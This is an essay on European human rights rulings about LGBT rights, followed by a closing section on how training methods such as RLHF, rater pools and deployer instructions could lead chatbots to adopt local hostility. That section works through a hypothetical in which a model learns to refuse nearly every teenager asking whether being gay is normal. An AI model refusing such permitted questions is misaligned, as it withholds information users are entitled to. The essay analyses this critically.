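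The comparison is imperfect, because Austria had introduced registered partnerships by the time of the judgment and Russia never offered any status. Still, it would have been odd for the Court to let Austria choose when to act because few states had acted, and to condemn Russia in the same year for not acting either.

Follesdal sides with the three dissenters in *Schalk and Kopf* and calls the decision a mistake, because there had been no national test of proportionality to defer to. Dothan's account also casts doubt on how the majority used consensus. He warns that a state that has never considered a question has not really decided it. Some states without partnership laws in 2010 may have rejected them, while others had not decided, but the Court counted the absence of a law as a reason to wait in either case.

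Other applicants have won when the law in most European states did not support them. When the Grand Chamber ruled against Greece in *Vallianatos* in 2013, most of the 47 states still gave same-sex couples no legal recognition. But Greece had already created civil unions and had to justify excluding same-sex couples from them. The Court also compared Greece with the narrower group of states that had such schemes, and noted that nearly all of them let same-sex couples join (§ 91).

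In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Grand Chamber ruled for Roma children whom Czech schools had placed in disproportionate numbers in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. It acknowledged that other European states had similar problems educating Roma children (§ 205), but this did not excuse the Czech Republic. As in *Vallianatos*, the applicants challenged unequal access to something the state already provided.

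The British cases about transgender people go further, because Britain had to create a form of recognition it did not have. In 1998 Kristina Sheffield and Rachel Horsham lost by eleven votes to nine, although only four of the 37 countries in a survey before the Court refused to change birth certificates. Christine Goodwin won in 2002. Tripkovic attributes the change to a new consensus, but McGoldrick points out that European practice had not changed much, and that the Court relied on a continuing international trend, with evidence from countries including Canada, South Africa and Singapore. A minority can therefore lose when most European countries support its position and win when the Court finds no common European approach, which suggests that how much agreement is enough depends partly on what the judges are prepared to do.

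After these cases, Benvenisti's 1999 criticism applies more narrowly. The Court now generally refuses to defer when a state targets a group that the Court recognises as a victim of prejudice, and it does not need a consensus to protect the group's freedom to assemble or speak. His objection to consensus still applies when a minority asks a state to create something new. The Grand Chamber's judgment came more than thirteen years after Fedotova and Shipitko tried to marry. The delay had several causes, but if the Court had decided their case promptly, the couple would probably have lost on the reasoning in *Schalk and Kopf*.

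Consensus could also disappear. McGoldrick writes that the Court generally assumes that human rights standards will rise, so that the margin tends to narrow over time, but Tripkovic observes that reasoning from consensus need not lead to greater protection. If several states repealed their partnership laws, a government could argue that the duty in *Fedotova* had lost part of its basis. The Court could reply that recognition concerns a person's identity and that the majority's hostility still cannot justify denying it, but in 2010 the importance of recognition to Schalk and Kopf was not enough for them to win.

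## Did the rulings change law or opinion, in Russia or elsewhere?

After losing these cases, Russia did not allow the marches, repeal the propaganda ban or recognise same-sex couples. It passed harsher laws, and the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022. Other governments have complied more often, though some have delayed for years. The effect on opinion is harder to establish, but it matters for how much weight Russia's surveys in *Fedotova* deserved as evidence.

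### Russia after the judgments

A state that loses a case in Strasbourg must pay any compensation the Court awards and correct the law or practice behind the violation. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, supervises this, mainly through diplomatic pressure. That pressure did not get Moscow to change its policy on Pride. In 2012 Alekseyev asked the city to approve marches for the next hundred years. The city refused, and the Moscow courts upheld the refusal.

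*Alekseyev and Others v. Russia* (2018) combined 51 applications that seven activists had lodged between February 2009 and January 2015. According to Irish Legal News' *Russia violated rights of seven activists by refusing to allow LGBT rallies*, the Court saw no difference from the 2010 case, unanimously found the same three violations, and said Russia would need a sustained, long-term effort to prevent more. By six votes to one, it awarded no damages because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient redress. Judge Helen Keller dissented because damages would have given Russia a financial incentive to act. She had good reason to doubt that another declaration would be enough, since Russia had already disregarded the 2010 judgment for eight years.

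The constitutional amendments of March 2020 made safeguarding marriage between a man and a woman a joint task of the federal and regional authorities (*Fedotova*, § 42). They also required the government to preserve traditional family values. They did not create a new ban on same-sex marriage, because the Family Code already excluded it. Russians voted on the amendments that summer, and officials reported that about 78% approved. But the vote did not measure support for the marriage clause, because the same package covered pensions and allowed Vladimir Putin to run for two more terms.

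The Grand Chamber's judgment in *Fedotova* had even less chance of changing Russian law, because in June 2022 Russia had passed legislation against carrying out any Strasbourg judgment that took effect after 15 March that year. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023) noted that Russia had not told the Court of any plan to recognise same-sex couples. These applicants received no damages for the violation either.

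In December 2022, less than three months after the Convention stopped applying to Russia, its parliament extended the propaganda ban from minors to people of all ages. This abandoned Russia's main justification in *Bayev*, the protection of children. Meduza's *Russia’s anti-LGBT crackdown is punishing homophobes, too* (2026) reports that the same reform banned the "promotion of pedophilia" and information that could make minors want to change their sex. In 2017 the Court had condemned St Petersburg for linking homosexuality with paedophilia in one law.

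In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT public movement" an extremist organisation. No such organisation exists, so it has no membership list. Meduza counted at least 14 criminal investigations and hundreds of administrative citations resulting from the ruling by late October 2026.

The first criminal case under the ruling concerned a bar in Orenburg. On 29 June 2026 a court sentenced its owner, Vyacheslav Khasanov, to seven years in prison, its manager to six years and three months, and its art director to two years and three months, according to The Moscow Times' *Orenburg Court Jails 3 Bar Workers for LGBTQ+ ‘Extremism’* (2026). In *Alekseyev* the Russian government had cited two dozen Moscow clubs, bars and similar venues as evidence that gay people could gather freely as long as they stayed off the streets. Publishers have also been prosecuted. The Moscow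 Times' *Former Popcorn Books Publisher Receives Suspended Sentence in LGBTQ+ ‘Extremism’ Trial* (2026) reports a four-year suspended sentence for Dmitry Protopopov, who had run two independent publishing houses.

Russia has punished some people who share the hostility it cited in Strasbourg. Vera Makeyeva, a pensioner in Kurgan, welcomed the ban on the "movement". Six months later she was fined 1,500 roubles, the same as Bayev, for old reposts of homophobic material that contained a rainbow flag. A Polish Catholic priest in Kirov added the flag to a post criticising his archbishop for supporting LGBTQ people. His fine was only 1,000 roubles, but because of it he lost his residence permit after 24 years in Russia. The courts in these cases punished the use of a symbol without considering what the person meant by it, so the law as enforced no longer reflects even the majority's view very accurately.

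The judgments probably did not cause this crackdown. The Council of Europe expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Ryazan had passed the first regional propaganda law more than four years before the first *Alekseyev* judgment. But the judgments did not prevent the crackdown, and nobody can now challenge the 2022 and 2023 measures in Strasbourg.

### Three cases against Lithuania

The principle that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance has been more useful outside Russia, including in disputes that did not involve gay people. In *Sekmadienis Ltd. v. Lithuania* (2018), an advertising company had promoted a designer's clothes with pictures of figures resembling Jesus and Mary and captions such as "Jesus, what trousers!" About a hundred people complained. The consumer protection authority found the advertisements contrary to public morals and fined the company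 the equivalent of about €580.

Lithuania argued that most of its population was Christian and must have found the advertisements offensive. The Court replied at § 82 that not every Christian would necessarily be offended. It held that even if most Lithuanians were offended, that would not be enough to justify restricting the advertisements, citing the principle from *Barankevich* and its use in the Russian cases. It unanimously found a breach of freedom of expression.

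*Sekmadienis* suggests that the principle protects anyone whose view is unpopular, since an advertising agency is not a vulnerable group with a history of discrimination and the Court did not accuse the offended Christians of prejudice. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), by contrast, the Court let Austria seize a satirical film about God, Jesus and Mary, saying that it could not disregard the fact that the overwhelming majority of Tyroleans were Roman Catholic (§ 56). *Sekmadienis* did not overrule that decision, and the advertisements were much milder than the film, but the size of the religious majority had lost most of its force as an argument.

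*Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020) concerned the state's duty to protect people from others. Pijus Beizaras posted a photograph on Facebook of himself kissing his partner, Mangirdas Levickas. It attracted hundreds of hateful comments, some calling for gay people to be killed or castrated. Prosecutors refused to investigate. A Lithuanian court upheld their decision, calling the couple's behaviour "eccentric" and saying that they should have considered that most Lithuanians valued the traditional family.

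The national court had used majority opinion to decide how much protection two men deserved from threats. The Strasbourg Court unanimously found discrimination, because the authorities' disapproval of the couple's open display of their relationship had affected the decision not to investigate. The ruling closes a gap that a narrow reading of *Alekseyev* might have left, where a state could leave gay people free to speak but make that freedom worthless by refusing to act against those who threaten them.

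*Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023) again concerned the protection of children. Neringa Dangvydė Macatė had written a book of six fairy tales, two of which included same-sex couples. After complaints, including one from members of parliament, the university that published it stopped distributing it. A year later it resumed distribution with a label warning that the book could harm children under 14. The authorities relied on a law against information that encouraged a concept of marriage and family different from the one in Lithuania's constitution.

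Lithuania also told the Grand Chamber that one tale was sexually explicit, because a princess and a shoemaker's daughter slept in each other's arms after their wedding. The judges disagreed and concluded that the authorities had wanted to keep children from reading that same-sex relationships were essentially equivalent to different-sex ones. They unanimously found a breach of freedom of expression. The ruling went further than *Bayev*, where the Court had accepted the protection of children as a legitimate aim but found the Russian ban a bad way to pursue it. In *Macatė* it held that restricting children's information about same-sex relationships solely because of sexual orientation served no legitimate aim, so a government could not justify such a restriction with better evidence or a milder penalty.

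Macatė died in 2020, before the judgment, and her mother continued the case. Lithuania's parliament declined to repeal the provision in 2023, but the country's Constitutional Court struck it down in December 2024. In April 2025 the same court held that the Civil Code could not limit partnerships to a man and a woman. Parliament defended the law in both Lithuania and Russia, and the main difference was that Lithuania's Constitutional Court was prepared to rule against it.

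### Four more countries without partnerships

The Court applied *Fedotova* to four other states within a year. Each government defended the lack of recognition somewhat differently.

Romania relied most directly on public opinion, arguing in *Buhuceanu and Others v. Romania* (May 2023), a case brought by 21 couples, that most Romanians disapproved of same-sex unions. The Court replied, as it had to Russia, that the majority's attitude could not outweigh the couples' interest in recognition, and it found a violation by five votes to two. Romanian opinion was also less clear than the government suggested. In 2018 campaigners had forced a referendum on defining marriage in the constitution as between a man and a woman. More than 90% of voters were in favour, but turnout was only about 21%, so the vote was invalid.

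In *Maymulakhin and Markiv v. Ukraine* (June 2023) the Court decided the case as one of discrimination, as Judge Pavli had wanted in *Fedotova*. The Ukrainian government had promised in 2015 to draft a partnership law, then dropped the plan, citing objections from regional councils and churches. It could hardly argue, then, that nobody had thought of recognition or that there had been too little time.

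Bulgaria and Poland relied more on local law than on local opinion. In *Koilova and Babulkova v. Bulgaria* (September 2023), two women had married in Britain, and the Bulgarian authorities refused to register them as married because the constitution describes marriage as a union between a man and a woman. In *Przybyszewska and Others v. Poland* (December 2023), Poland cited its constitution's protection of marriage and the country's traditions. The Court found violations in both cases. A constitution that limits marriage to a man and a woman does not explain why the state offers two women no other status.

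None of the four parliaments had passed a partnership law by the middle of 2025. In August 2024 Bulgaria banned the "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual orientation in schools, a ban that is hard to reconcile with *Bayev* or *Macatė*. In Poland, Donald Tusk's government took office the day after the judgment and wanted to create partnerships, but a conservative party in its coalition objected. In October 2025 the coalition announced a weaker bill on the status of a "closest person".

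Earlier judgments on recognition had quicker effects. Greece opened civil unions to same-sex couples in 2015, two years after *Vallianatos*, and Italy introduced them in 2016, a year after *Oliari*. In both countries, politicians who already supported the change could cite the judgment as a reason not to delay it.

Laurence Helfer, a professor of law, and Erik Voeten, a political scientist, tested whether this holds more generally in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014). They compared the timing of the Court's rulings on gay and transgender people with the timing of reforms across Europe, and found that a ruling against one country made reform in others more likely. The effect was especially large where public acceptance was low, provided that national courts could use Strasbourg precedents to strike down laws or that the government was not ideologically opposed to equality.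 Some of the effect may reflect the Court's tendency to rule for applicants when Europe is already changing, as it did in *Fedotova*, although Helfer and Voeten tried to separate the two. The later cases fit these conditions well. Lithuania's constitutional court acted, whereas Russia's had upheld the propaganda ban, which the Russian government fully supported.

### Hungary's ban and its partial repeal

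Hungary was a harder test than Lithuania, because its government spent years passing hostile laws inside the European Union. In June 2021 parliament passed a child protection law that prohibited showing minors content that depicted or promoted homosexuality or gender transition. The government then asked voters to endorse its policy in a referendum held on the same day as the April 2022 general election. OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2022) described the referendum's four questions as related to the law.

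The referendum was valid only if more than half of all registered voters cast valid ballots. Campaigners urged people to spoil their ballots, and well over a million did. Hungary Today put the valid responses at 47–48%, just short of the threshold. One question was whether voters supported school classes on sexual orientation without parental consent. Daily News Hungary's *It's official* reports that 92.32% of valid answers were "no", which amounts to about 44% of the electorate. The question was about parental consent, not about whether a film with a gay character should be off limits to a seventeen-year-old. Like much of the British military survey in *Smith and Grady*, it seemed worded to get the answer the government wanted.

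In 2025 Hungary's government extended its argument about protecting children to marches. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary* (2026) reports that in March parliament banned Pride and other public LGBT events, introduced fines for participants and authorised facial recognition to identify them. A month later parliament put the policy into the constitution by 140 votes to 21, according to JURIST's *Hungary parliament passes constitutional amendment banning LGBTQ+ events*. This gave Hungarian police the clear legal authority that Moscow's officials had lacked, but it would not have met the Court's objections in *Alekseyev*, which did not rest on lawfulness.

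The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would hold the march as a municipal event, but police still banned it. Sasipornkarn (2026) reports in *Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march* that an estimated 200,000 people marched on 28 June 2025, a record for Budapest Pride. The authorities said they would not fine the marchers but opened a criminal investigation of the mayor. In September police banned a march in Pécs, arguing that the pink triangle, the symbol for gay victims of the Nazis, "displayed" homosexuality. Hungary's Supreme Court upheld that ban.

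The European Commission had already taken the 2021 law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which enforces EU law and is separate from the Court in Strasbourg. Hungary lost on every point in *Commission v. Hungary* (C-769/22), decided on 21 April 2026. The court's press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026), sets out reasoning close to that in *Bayev* and *Macatė*. The EU judges accepted that states have some latitude in deciding what content harms minors, but held that states must not discriminate when using it. Hungary's law treated any portrayal of homosexuality or gender transition as harmful, whatever it contained. The judges found that this showed a preference for some identities and stigmatised others.

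They then went further than the Strasbourg Court had in *Bayev*. They found that the law undermined the very essence of several fundamental rights, so neither children's interests nor parents' convictions could justify it. They also held that Hungary could not defend it by appealing to national identity. This was the first case in which the EU court found that a state had separately breached Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the Union's founding values, including equality and the rights of minorities. De Groot (2026), in *Hungary’s anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, adds that the court had never before found a violation of human dignity.

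By then Hungarian voters had removed the government that passed the law. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán and won a two-thirds majority. Magyar had avoided gay rights during the campaign, according to Ellerton (2026), in *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the “Homo-Propaganda” Law*, so the result was not a vote for them. In May his designated justice minister said that Hungary would have to amend the law because of the ruling. Statement's *Hungary to Amend LGBT Content Law After EU Court Ruling* (2026) also notes that the case had contributed to the freezing of billions of euros in EU funds. In June Lavers (2026) reported the end of the case against Karácsony in *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*, and Budapest Pride took place that month under the new government.

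On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on "depicting" and "promoting" homosexuality and gender transition from the child protection law. The new text covers content that could seriously impair a child's development, without mentioning sexual orientation. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) quotes a state secretary, Szilvia Gyurkó, who said the aim was to stop linking child protection "in any way to sexual orientation or gender identities". Human rights groups welcomed the vote and called for a review of the other discriminatory provisions from Orbán's time. One of these, a 2020 ban on legal gender recognition for transgender people, still applied.

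It is hard to say how much of this the ruling achieved. Orbán's government had kept the law for almost five years and tightened the policy while the case was pending, so the change of government was probably necessary. But the new prime minister was cautious, and as late as June he had announced no specific measures. The judgment, backed by frozen funds and the threat of fines, gave him a reason to act that did not require him to campaign for an unpopular minority. Strasbourg judgments carry no comparable financial threat.

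### Does law shape opinion?

In *Fedotova*, the Commissioner for Human Rights told the Court that acceptance falls when leaders promote homophobic policies and rises after legal recognition. The best-known Russian figures only partly support the first claim. The Levada Centre has asked Russians over many years whether gay men and lesbians should have the same rights as other citizens:

| Year | Agree | Disagree |
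|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 51% | 35% |
| 2013 | 39% | 47% |
| 2019 | 47% | 43% |
| 2021 | 33% | 59% |

Support for equal rights fell before the federal propaganda law could have had much effect, while regions were passing their own bans. It then recovered for several years while the law was in force. The steepest fall came between 2019 and 2021. That period included the campaign for the constitutional amendments, in which a widely shared video presented adoption by a gay couple as the alternative to a "yes" vote. The timing fits the idea that political campaigns move opinion more than statutes do. However, four surveys without a comparison group cannot establish a cause, and some respondents may have become more reluctant to tell interviewers that they supported gay people.

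In *The influence of the 'gay-propaganda' law on violence against LGBTIQ people in Russia* (2021), the sociologist Alexander Kondakov identified 1,056 hate crimes against 853 people, 365 of whom died, in Russian criminal rulings from 2010 to 2020. He found more of these crimes after the 2013 law than before it. This could mean that the law encouraged attackers, which would fit the Court's statement in *Bayev* that such laws encourage homophobia. But court records miss crimes that victims do not report, and changes in how courts describe or publish cases can also alter the count.

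Studies of the legal recognition of same-sex couples give somewhat better evidence, because countries introduced it at different times. *Do laws shape attitudes?* (Cevat Aksoy and colleagues, 2020) uses eight rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2016, to compare changes in attitudes in countries that had recognised same-sex couples with changes in countries that had not yet done so. Attitudes towards gay people began to improve only once the laws took effect. The researchers found no similar change in views on other social issues, which makes it less likely that these countries were simply becoming more liberal generally.

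However, governments tend to pass such laws when they expect the public to accept them, and the campaign for a law may persuade people as much as the law itself. The finding is therefore better evidence about countries such as Ireland or Finland than about what would happen if Russia introduced partnerships against the wishes of most of its people.

American research comes closer to that situation, because the US Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage in June 2015, including states where most people opposed it. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck followed 1,063 people through five surveys before and after the ruling. Afterwards, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. In a separate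 experiment before the decision, people who read that a favourable ruling was likely became more supportive. A ruling can apparently change people's beliefs about what others think quite quickly, while their own views change more slowly or not at all.

In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Eugene Ofosu and colleagues analysed tests and questionnaires that about a million Americans had completed online between 2005 and 2016. Bias was already falling, and it fell roughly twice as fast in states after they legalised same-sex marriage. But in 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the Supreme Court's ruling, bias increased afterwards. The increase may be a warning to courts that overrule local majorities, but federal judges had also imposed same-sex marriage on many of the other states, and the participants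 were volunteers who chose to visit a website about bias. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Benjamin Bishin and colleagues used experiments and surveys around earlier US court decisions to look for a backlash and found none, even among groups inclined to dislike gay people.

Opinion can also improve without legal recognition. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that the share of Ukrainians who thought LGBT people should have the same rights as others rose from about 64% in 2022 to about 70% in 2024, although parliament had not created legal partnerships for same-sex couples. The war may explain part of the rise, since gay soldiers became more visible and many Ukrainians wanted to distance their country from Russia.

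The evidence is therefore good enough to reject Russia's assumption that public hostility is fixed and the law can only respond to it, but not good enough to predict that a Strasbourg judgment will make a hostile country more tolerant. Russia's use of the 2021 surveys would be unsound even if the propaganda law had changed nobody's mind, because the state had spent eight years fining people who told children that gay relationships were as good as any other before it showed the Court how many Russians disagreed with them.

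## How can an AI system come to enforce a local majority's view?

Russia used its surveys in court to defend a law, and a company can use the same kind of survey to train a chatbot, which may then withhold information that no law forbids. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then train them further to answer requests. A model can pick up local opinion from that writing, from the people who rate its answers, from deliberate tuning to a country's survey results, and from the instructions of the company that deploys it. A developer may intend some of these effects and not notice others.

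### The text a model learns from

A model tends to reproduce attitudes that are common in its training text, and the law can affect what that text contains. Russia's propaganda ban now covers audiences of all ages, so Russian publishers and website owners have good reason to remove favourable accounts of gay life. If a model were trained mainly on what remained, unfavourable accounts would make up a larger share of its training text.

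It is less certain how much this matters in practice. In an early study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues gave a language model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not necessarily make its answers closest to those of people who spoke the language. Telling the model to consider a particular country's perspective moved its answers towards opinion there, but they sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes.

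Those results come from one model in 2023, and newer models may behave differently. In that model, an explicit instruction had a clearer effect than the language of the question. The results also weaken a simple objection to local adaptation, because an unadapted model is not neutral and may just be closer to American opinion.

### How 69% of raters can produce nearly 100% refusals

Ratings are a more direct route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same request and choose one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty discourages large departures from the reference model, the version the language model started as. RLHF is a form of preference aggregation, meaning any method that turns many people's judgements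 into one standard for an AI system's behaviour.

Suppose a developer hires raters in one country and shows them two responses to a teenager who asks whether it is normal to be gay. One response answers the question, the other declines to discuss it, and 69% of the raters prefer the refusal. That figure is hypothetical, but it matches the share of hostile respondents in the surveys Russia cited in *Fedotova*.

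The standard reward model uses a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, r:

P(refusal preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_refusal − r_answer)))

If this probability is 0.69, the reward gap is

r_refusal − r_answer = ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.80

The developer then looks for the response probabilities, π, that maximise the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution gives each response y the probability

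π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model refuses half the time and answers half the time, this simplifies to

π(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.80/β))

The same raters therefore produce very different models, depending on a setting that none of them chose:

| Penalty weight β | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
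| 0.1 | 99.97% |

With a weight of 1, the model refuses as often as the raters preferred a refusal. With a weight of 0.1, it refuses about 99.97% of the time. Training rewards a high average score, which the model gets by giving the more popular response almost every time. At the lower weight, the starting point makes little difference. If the reference model had refused only 10% of the time, the trained model would still refuse 99.7% of the time with a weight of 0.1, but only about 20% of the time with a weight of 1.

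The calculation is idealised, because real training may stop before it reaches this solution and a real model can choose among far more than two responses. But 0.1 is a common setting for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model and has the same ideal solution. A developer can also set the model to always pick its most probable response, which would turn even the 69% into 100%.

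Jiancong Xiao and colleagues called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They replaced the usual penalty with one that makes the model's response probabilities match the reward model's preferences, and reported a 29% to 41% improvement on their measure of that match. In the example, their method would restore the 69%, which is more faithful to the raters, but most of the teenagers who asked would still get no answer.

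### Voting without a ballot

Raters usually compare more than two kinds of response, and training then works like an election. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count when the data leaves out something that affects people's ratings, such as who they are or what they value. Under this rule, an option earns a point from each voter for every option the voter ranks below it.

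The rule can favour a compromise. Take 100 raters and three responses: a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer. Suppose 49 rank them in that order, 20 put the cautious answer first and the refusal second, and 31 put the full answer first and the refusal last. The refusal gets 118 points, the cautious answer 120 and the full answer 62, so the cautious answer wins. If the developer had never shown the raters a cautious answer, the refusal would have won, because 69 of the 100 prefer it to the full answer.

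The choice of responses to compare can matter as much as the choice of raters. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues studied representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 language models. When the responses are all alike, raters who want something different cannot show it. The researchers also found that prompting a model for deliberately varied responses helped later training capture how people's preferences differ. They used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons.

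Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in order to influence the model. An organised group could exaggerate its objections, much as Moscow's officials planned to use petitions against the Pride march. The researchers' method estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In their experiments, it detected hidden disagreement and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Developers can use a wide range of scores to identify responses that raters disagree about, but not to decide whose view should prevail.

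Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an answer to that question in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They reported that this raised the win rate for minority groups, a measure of how well the responses suited them, by over 33% without making the model worse for the majority. In the example with two responses, if both sides felt equally strongly, the method would aim for refusals about half the time, however large the majority was.

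These methods protect people who hold a minority opinion, but those people may not be the ones the opinion is about. Most of the 31 raters who wanted a full answer would probably be heterosexual. If only three of the 100 raters were gay, software that groups raters by their preferences might never identify them. In a hostile country, a developer who asked raters about their sexual orientation could endanger them. Tests on disagreements about style also cannot show how well a method works when one group wants to limit the information another group receives.

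### Tuning a model to a country

A developer can also deliberately make a model reflect a particular population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, defines three ways a model could represent people who disagree. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the target population does. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective when someone directs it to. An Overton model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable.

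The three designs would treat the teenager differently. A distributional model that matched the raters would refuse 69% of the time, so whether a particular teenager got an answer would depend on chance. A model steered towards the country's dominant view might refuse every time, though the same technique could let the teenager ask for a gay person's perspective. An Overton model should describe several views, including the view that being gay is normal. But in a hostile country, a window based on local opinion might leave that view out, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged that the window could be hard to define.

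Researchers have already built tools for much of this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment with particular groups and cultures as a popular use of steerable models. It also names OpinionQA and the dataset by Durmus and colleagues as two widely used tests of whether a model's answers match survey results. A model scores well on such a test by reproducing a population's answers, including hostile ones, and the test does not measure whether those answers harm anyone.

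The same overview describes PERSONA, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 simulated users with invented profiles. Simulation makes it easy to include members of small minorities, but their simulated preferences depend on what the model has learned about such people, which may be a stereotype.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to show more than one view. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with models of particular communities and needed another model to merge their contributions into one answer. The single model would be easier for a small company to run, but whether it protects an unpopular group still depends on which perspectives the developer counts as legitimate during training.

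Checking a model's answers may not reveal what it has learned. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models reached decisions in the way an organisation's policy required. In one area tested, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. A housing agency could therefore find that a model's decisions were mostly right and miss that it was applying the wrong standard to same-sex couples, especially if the test included few such couples.

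### OpenAI's rules on local law and local opinion

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle such pressures. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override "root" or "system" rules. Users and companies that build products on the model can change many other rules. "Guidelines" are the weakest, because context alone can override them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, mainly about teenagers and about how models handle false premises and describe their own limits.

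OpenAI gives local law much more influence than local opinion. Under a system-level rule in the 2025 version, a model should follow "applicable local law for local deployments", consistent with red-line principles under which human rights are "paramount". If the law requires the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information it removed and why. In a country with a law like Russia's, the teenager might therefore get a censored answer but would know that the law was the reason. The red lines also rule out helping with persecution and "targeted or scaled exclusion", but OpenAI does not say whether a ban on favourable speech about gay people would cross them.

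OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. It adds that localisation "may affect language or tone" but cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. That promise covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers that build on its models to follow the same principles, but does not require it.

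The promise is also easier to apply to facts than to moral questions. The 2025 *Model Spec* tells models to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance" on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI does not say which approach applies to equal rights for gay people, so a model could treat them as an open question in one conversation and as a basic right in another.

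OpenAI wants a model to give each view on a topic attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but does not specify whose acceptance counts. If a model measured acceptance within one country, a hostile majority's view would get most of the space there. Evidence might count against that view, as it would on whether a banner can change a child's sexual orientation, but evidence cannot settle every moral disagreement.

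A refusal is harder to classify. OpenAI has a rule that no topic is off limits, and explains that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That reasoning applies well to the teenager's question. But the rule most directly against such a refusal is only a guideline, one of OpenAI's weakest rules, and the ban on localisation overriding OpenAI's principles covers only those above guideline level. However, a separate rule forbids models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by refusing to engage with controversial topics. A refusal based only on local disapproval would therefore be hard to defend under OpenAI's rules as a whole.

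Protected groups have firmer guarantees under two root-level rules. A model must not produce content that demeans people for characteristics such as sexual orientation, and it must not discriminate on protected traits when it helps someone make a decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate, and the model should decline. But the rule on fair decisions has an exception for differences that are "legally or contextually required". OpenAI's example is an age limit, though a landlord in a country that did not recognise same-sex couples could argue that the exception also covered treating them differently.

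### When the deploying company takes a side

A company that deploys a model can give it instructions that users never see. OpenAI's rule on objectivity is a default that developers can override. OpenAI gives the example of a developer that tells a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same reasoning, a broadcaster or ministry could have a chatbot argue that the state should recognise only marriages between a man and a woman, as long as the chatbot did not demean gay people or break another rule that the developer could not change.

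OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) gives a reason for leaving so many decisions to others. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reasonable worry about a company whose products are used worldwide. But when OpenAI leaves a decision to whoever deploys the model, users from an unpopular group have little influence over it and may not find out that it was made.

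Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on the model's judgement and less on ranked rules. Anthropic describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. By default, Claude should be even-handed and keep its own opinions to itself on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values. Where the evidence is clear, it should generally say so plainly. Companies that deploy Claude can restrict or adjust its behaviour for a legitimate business reason, but Claude should refuse any instruction to help with illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics.

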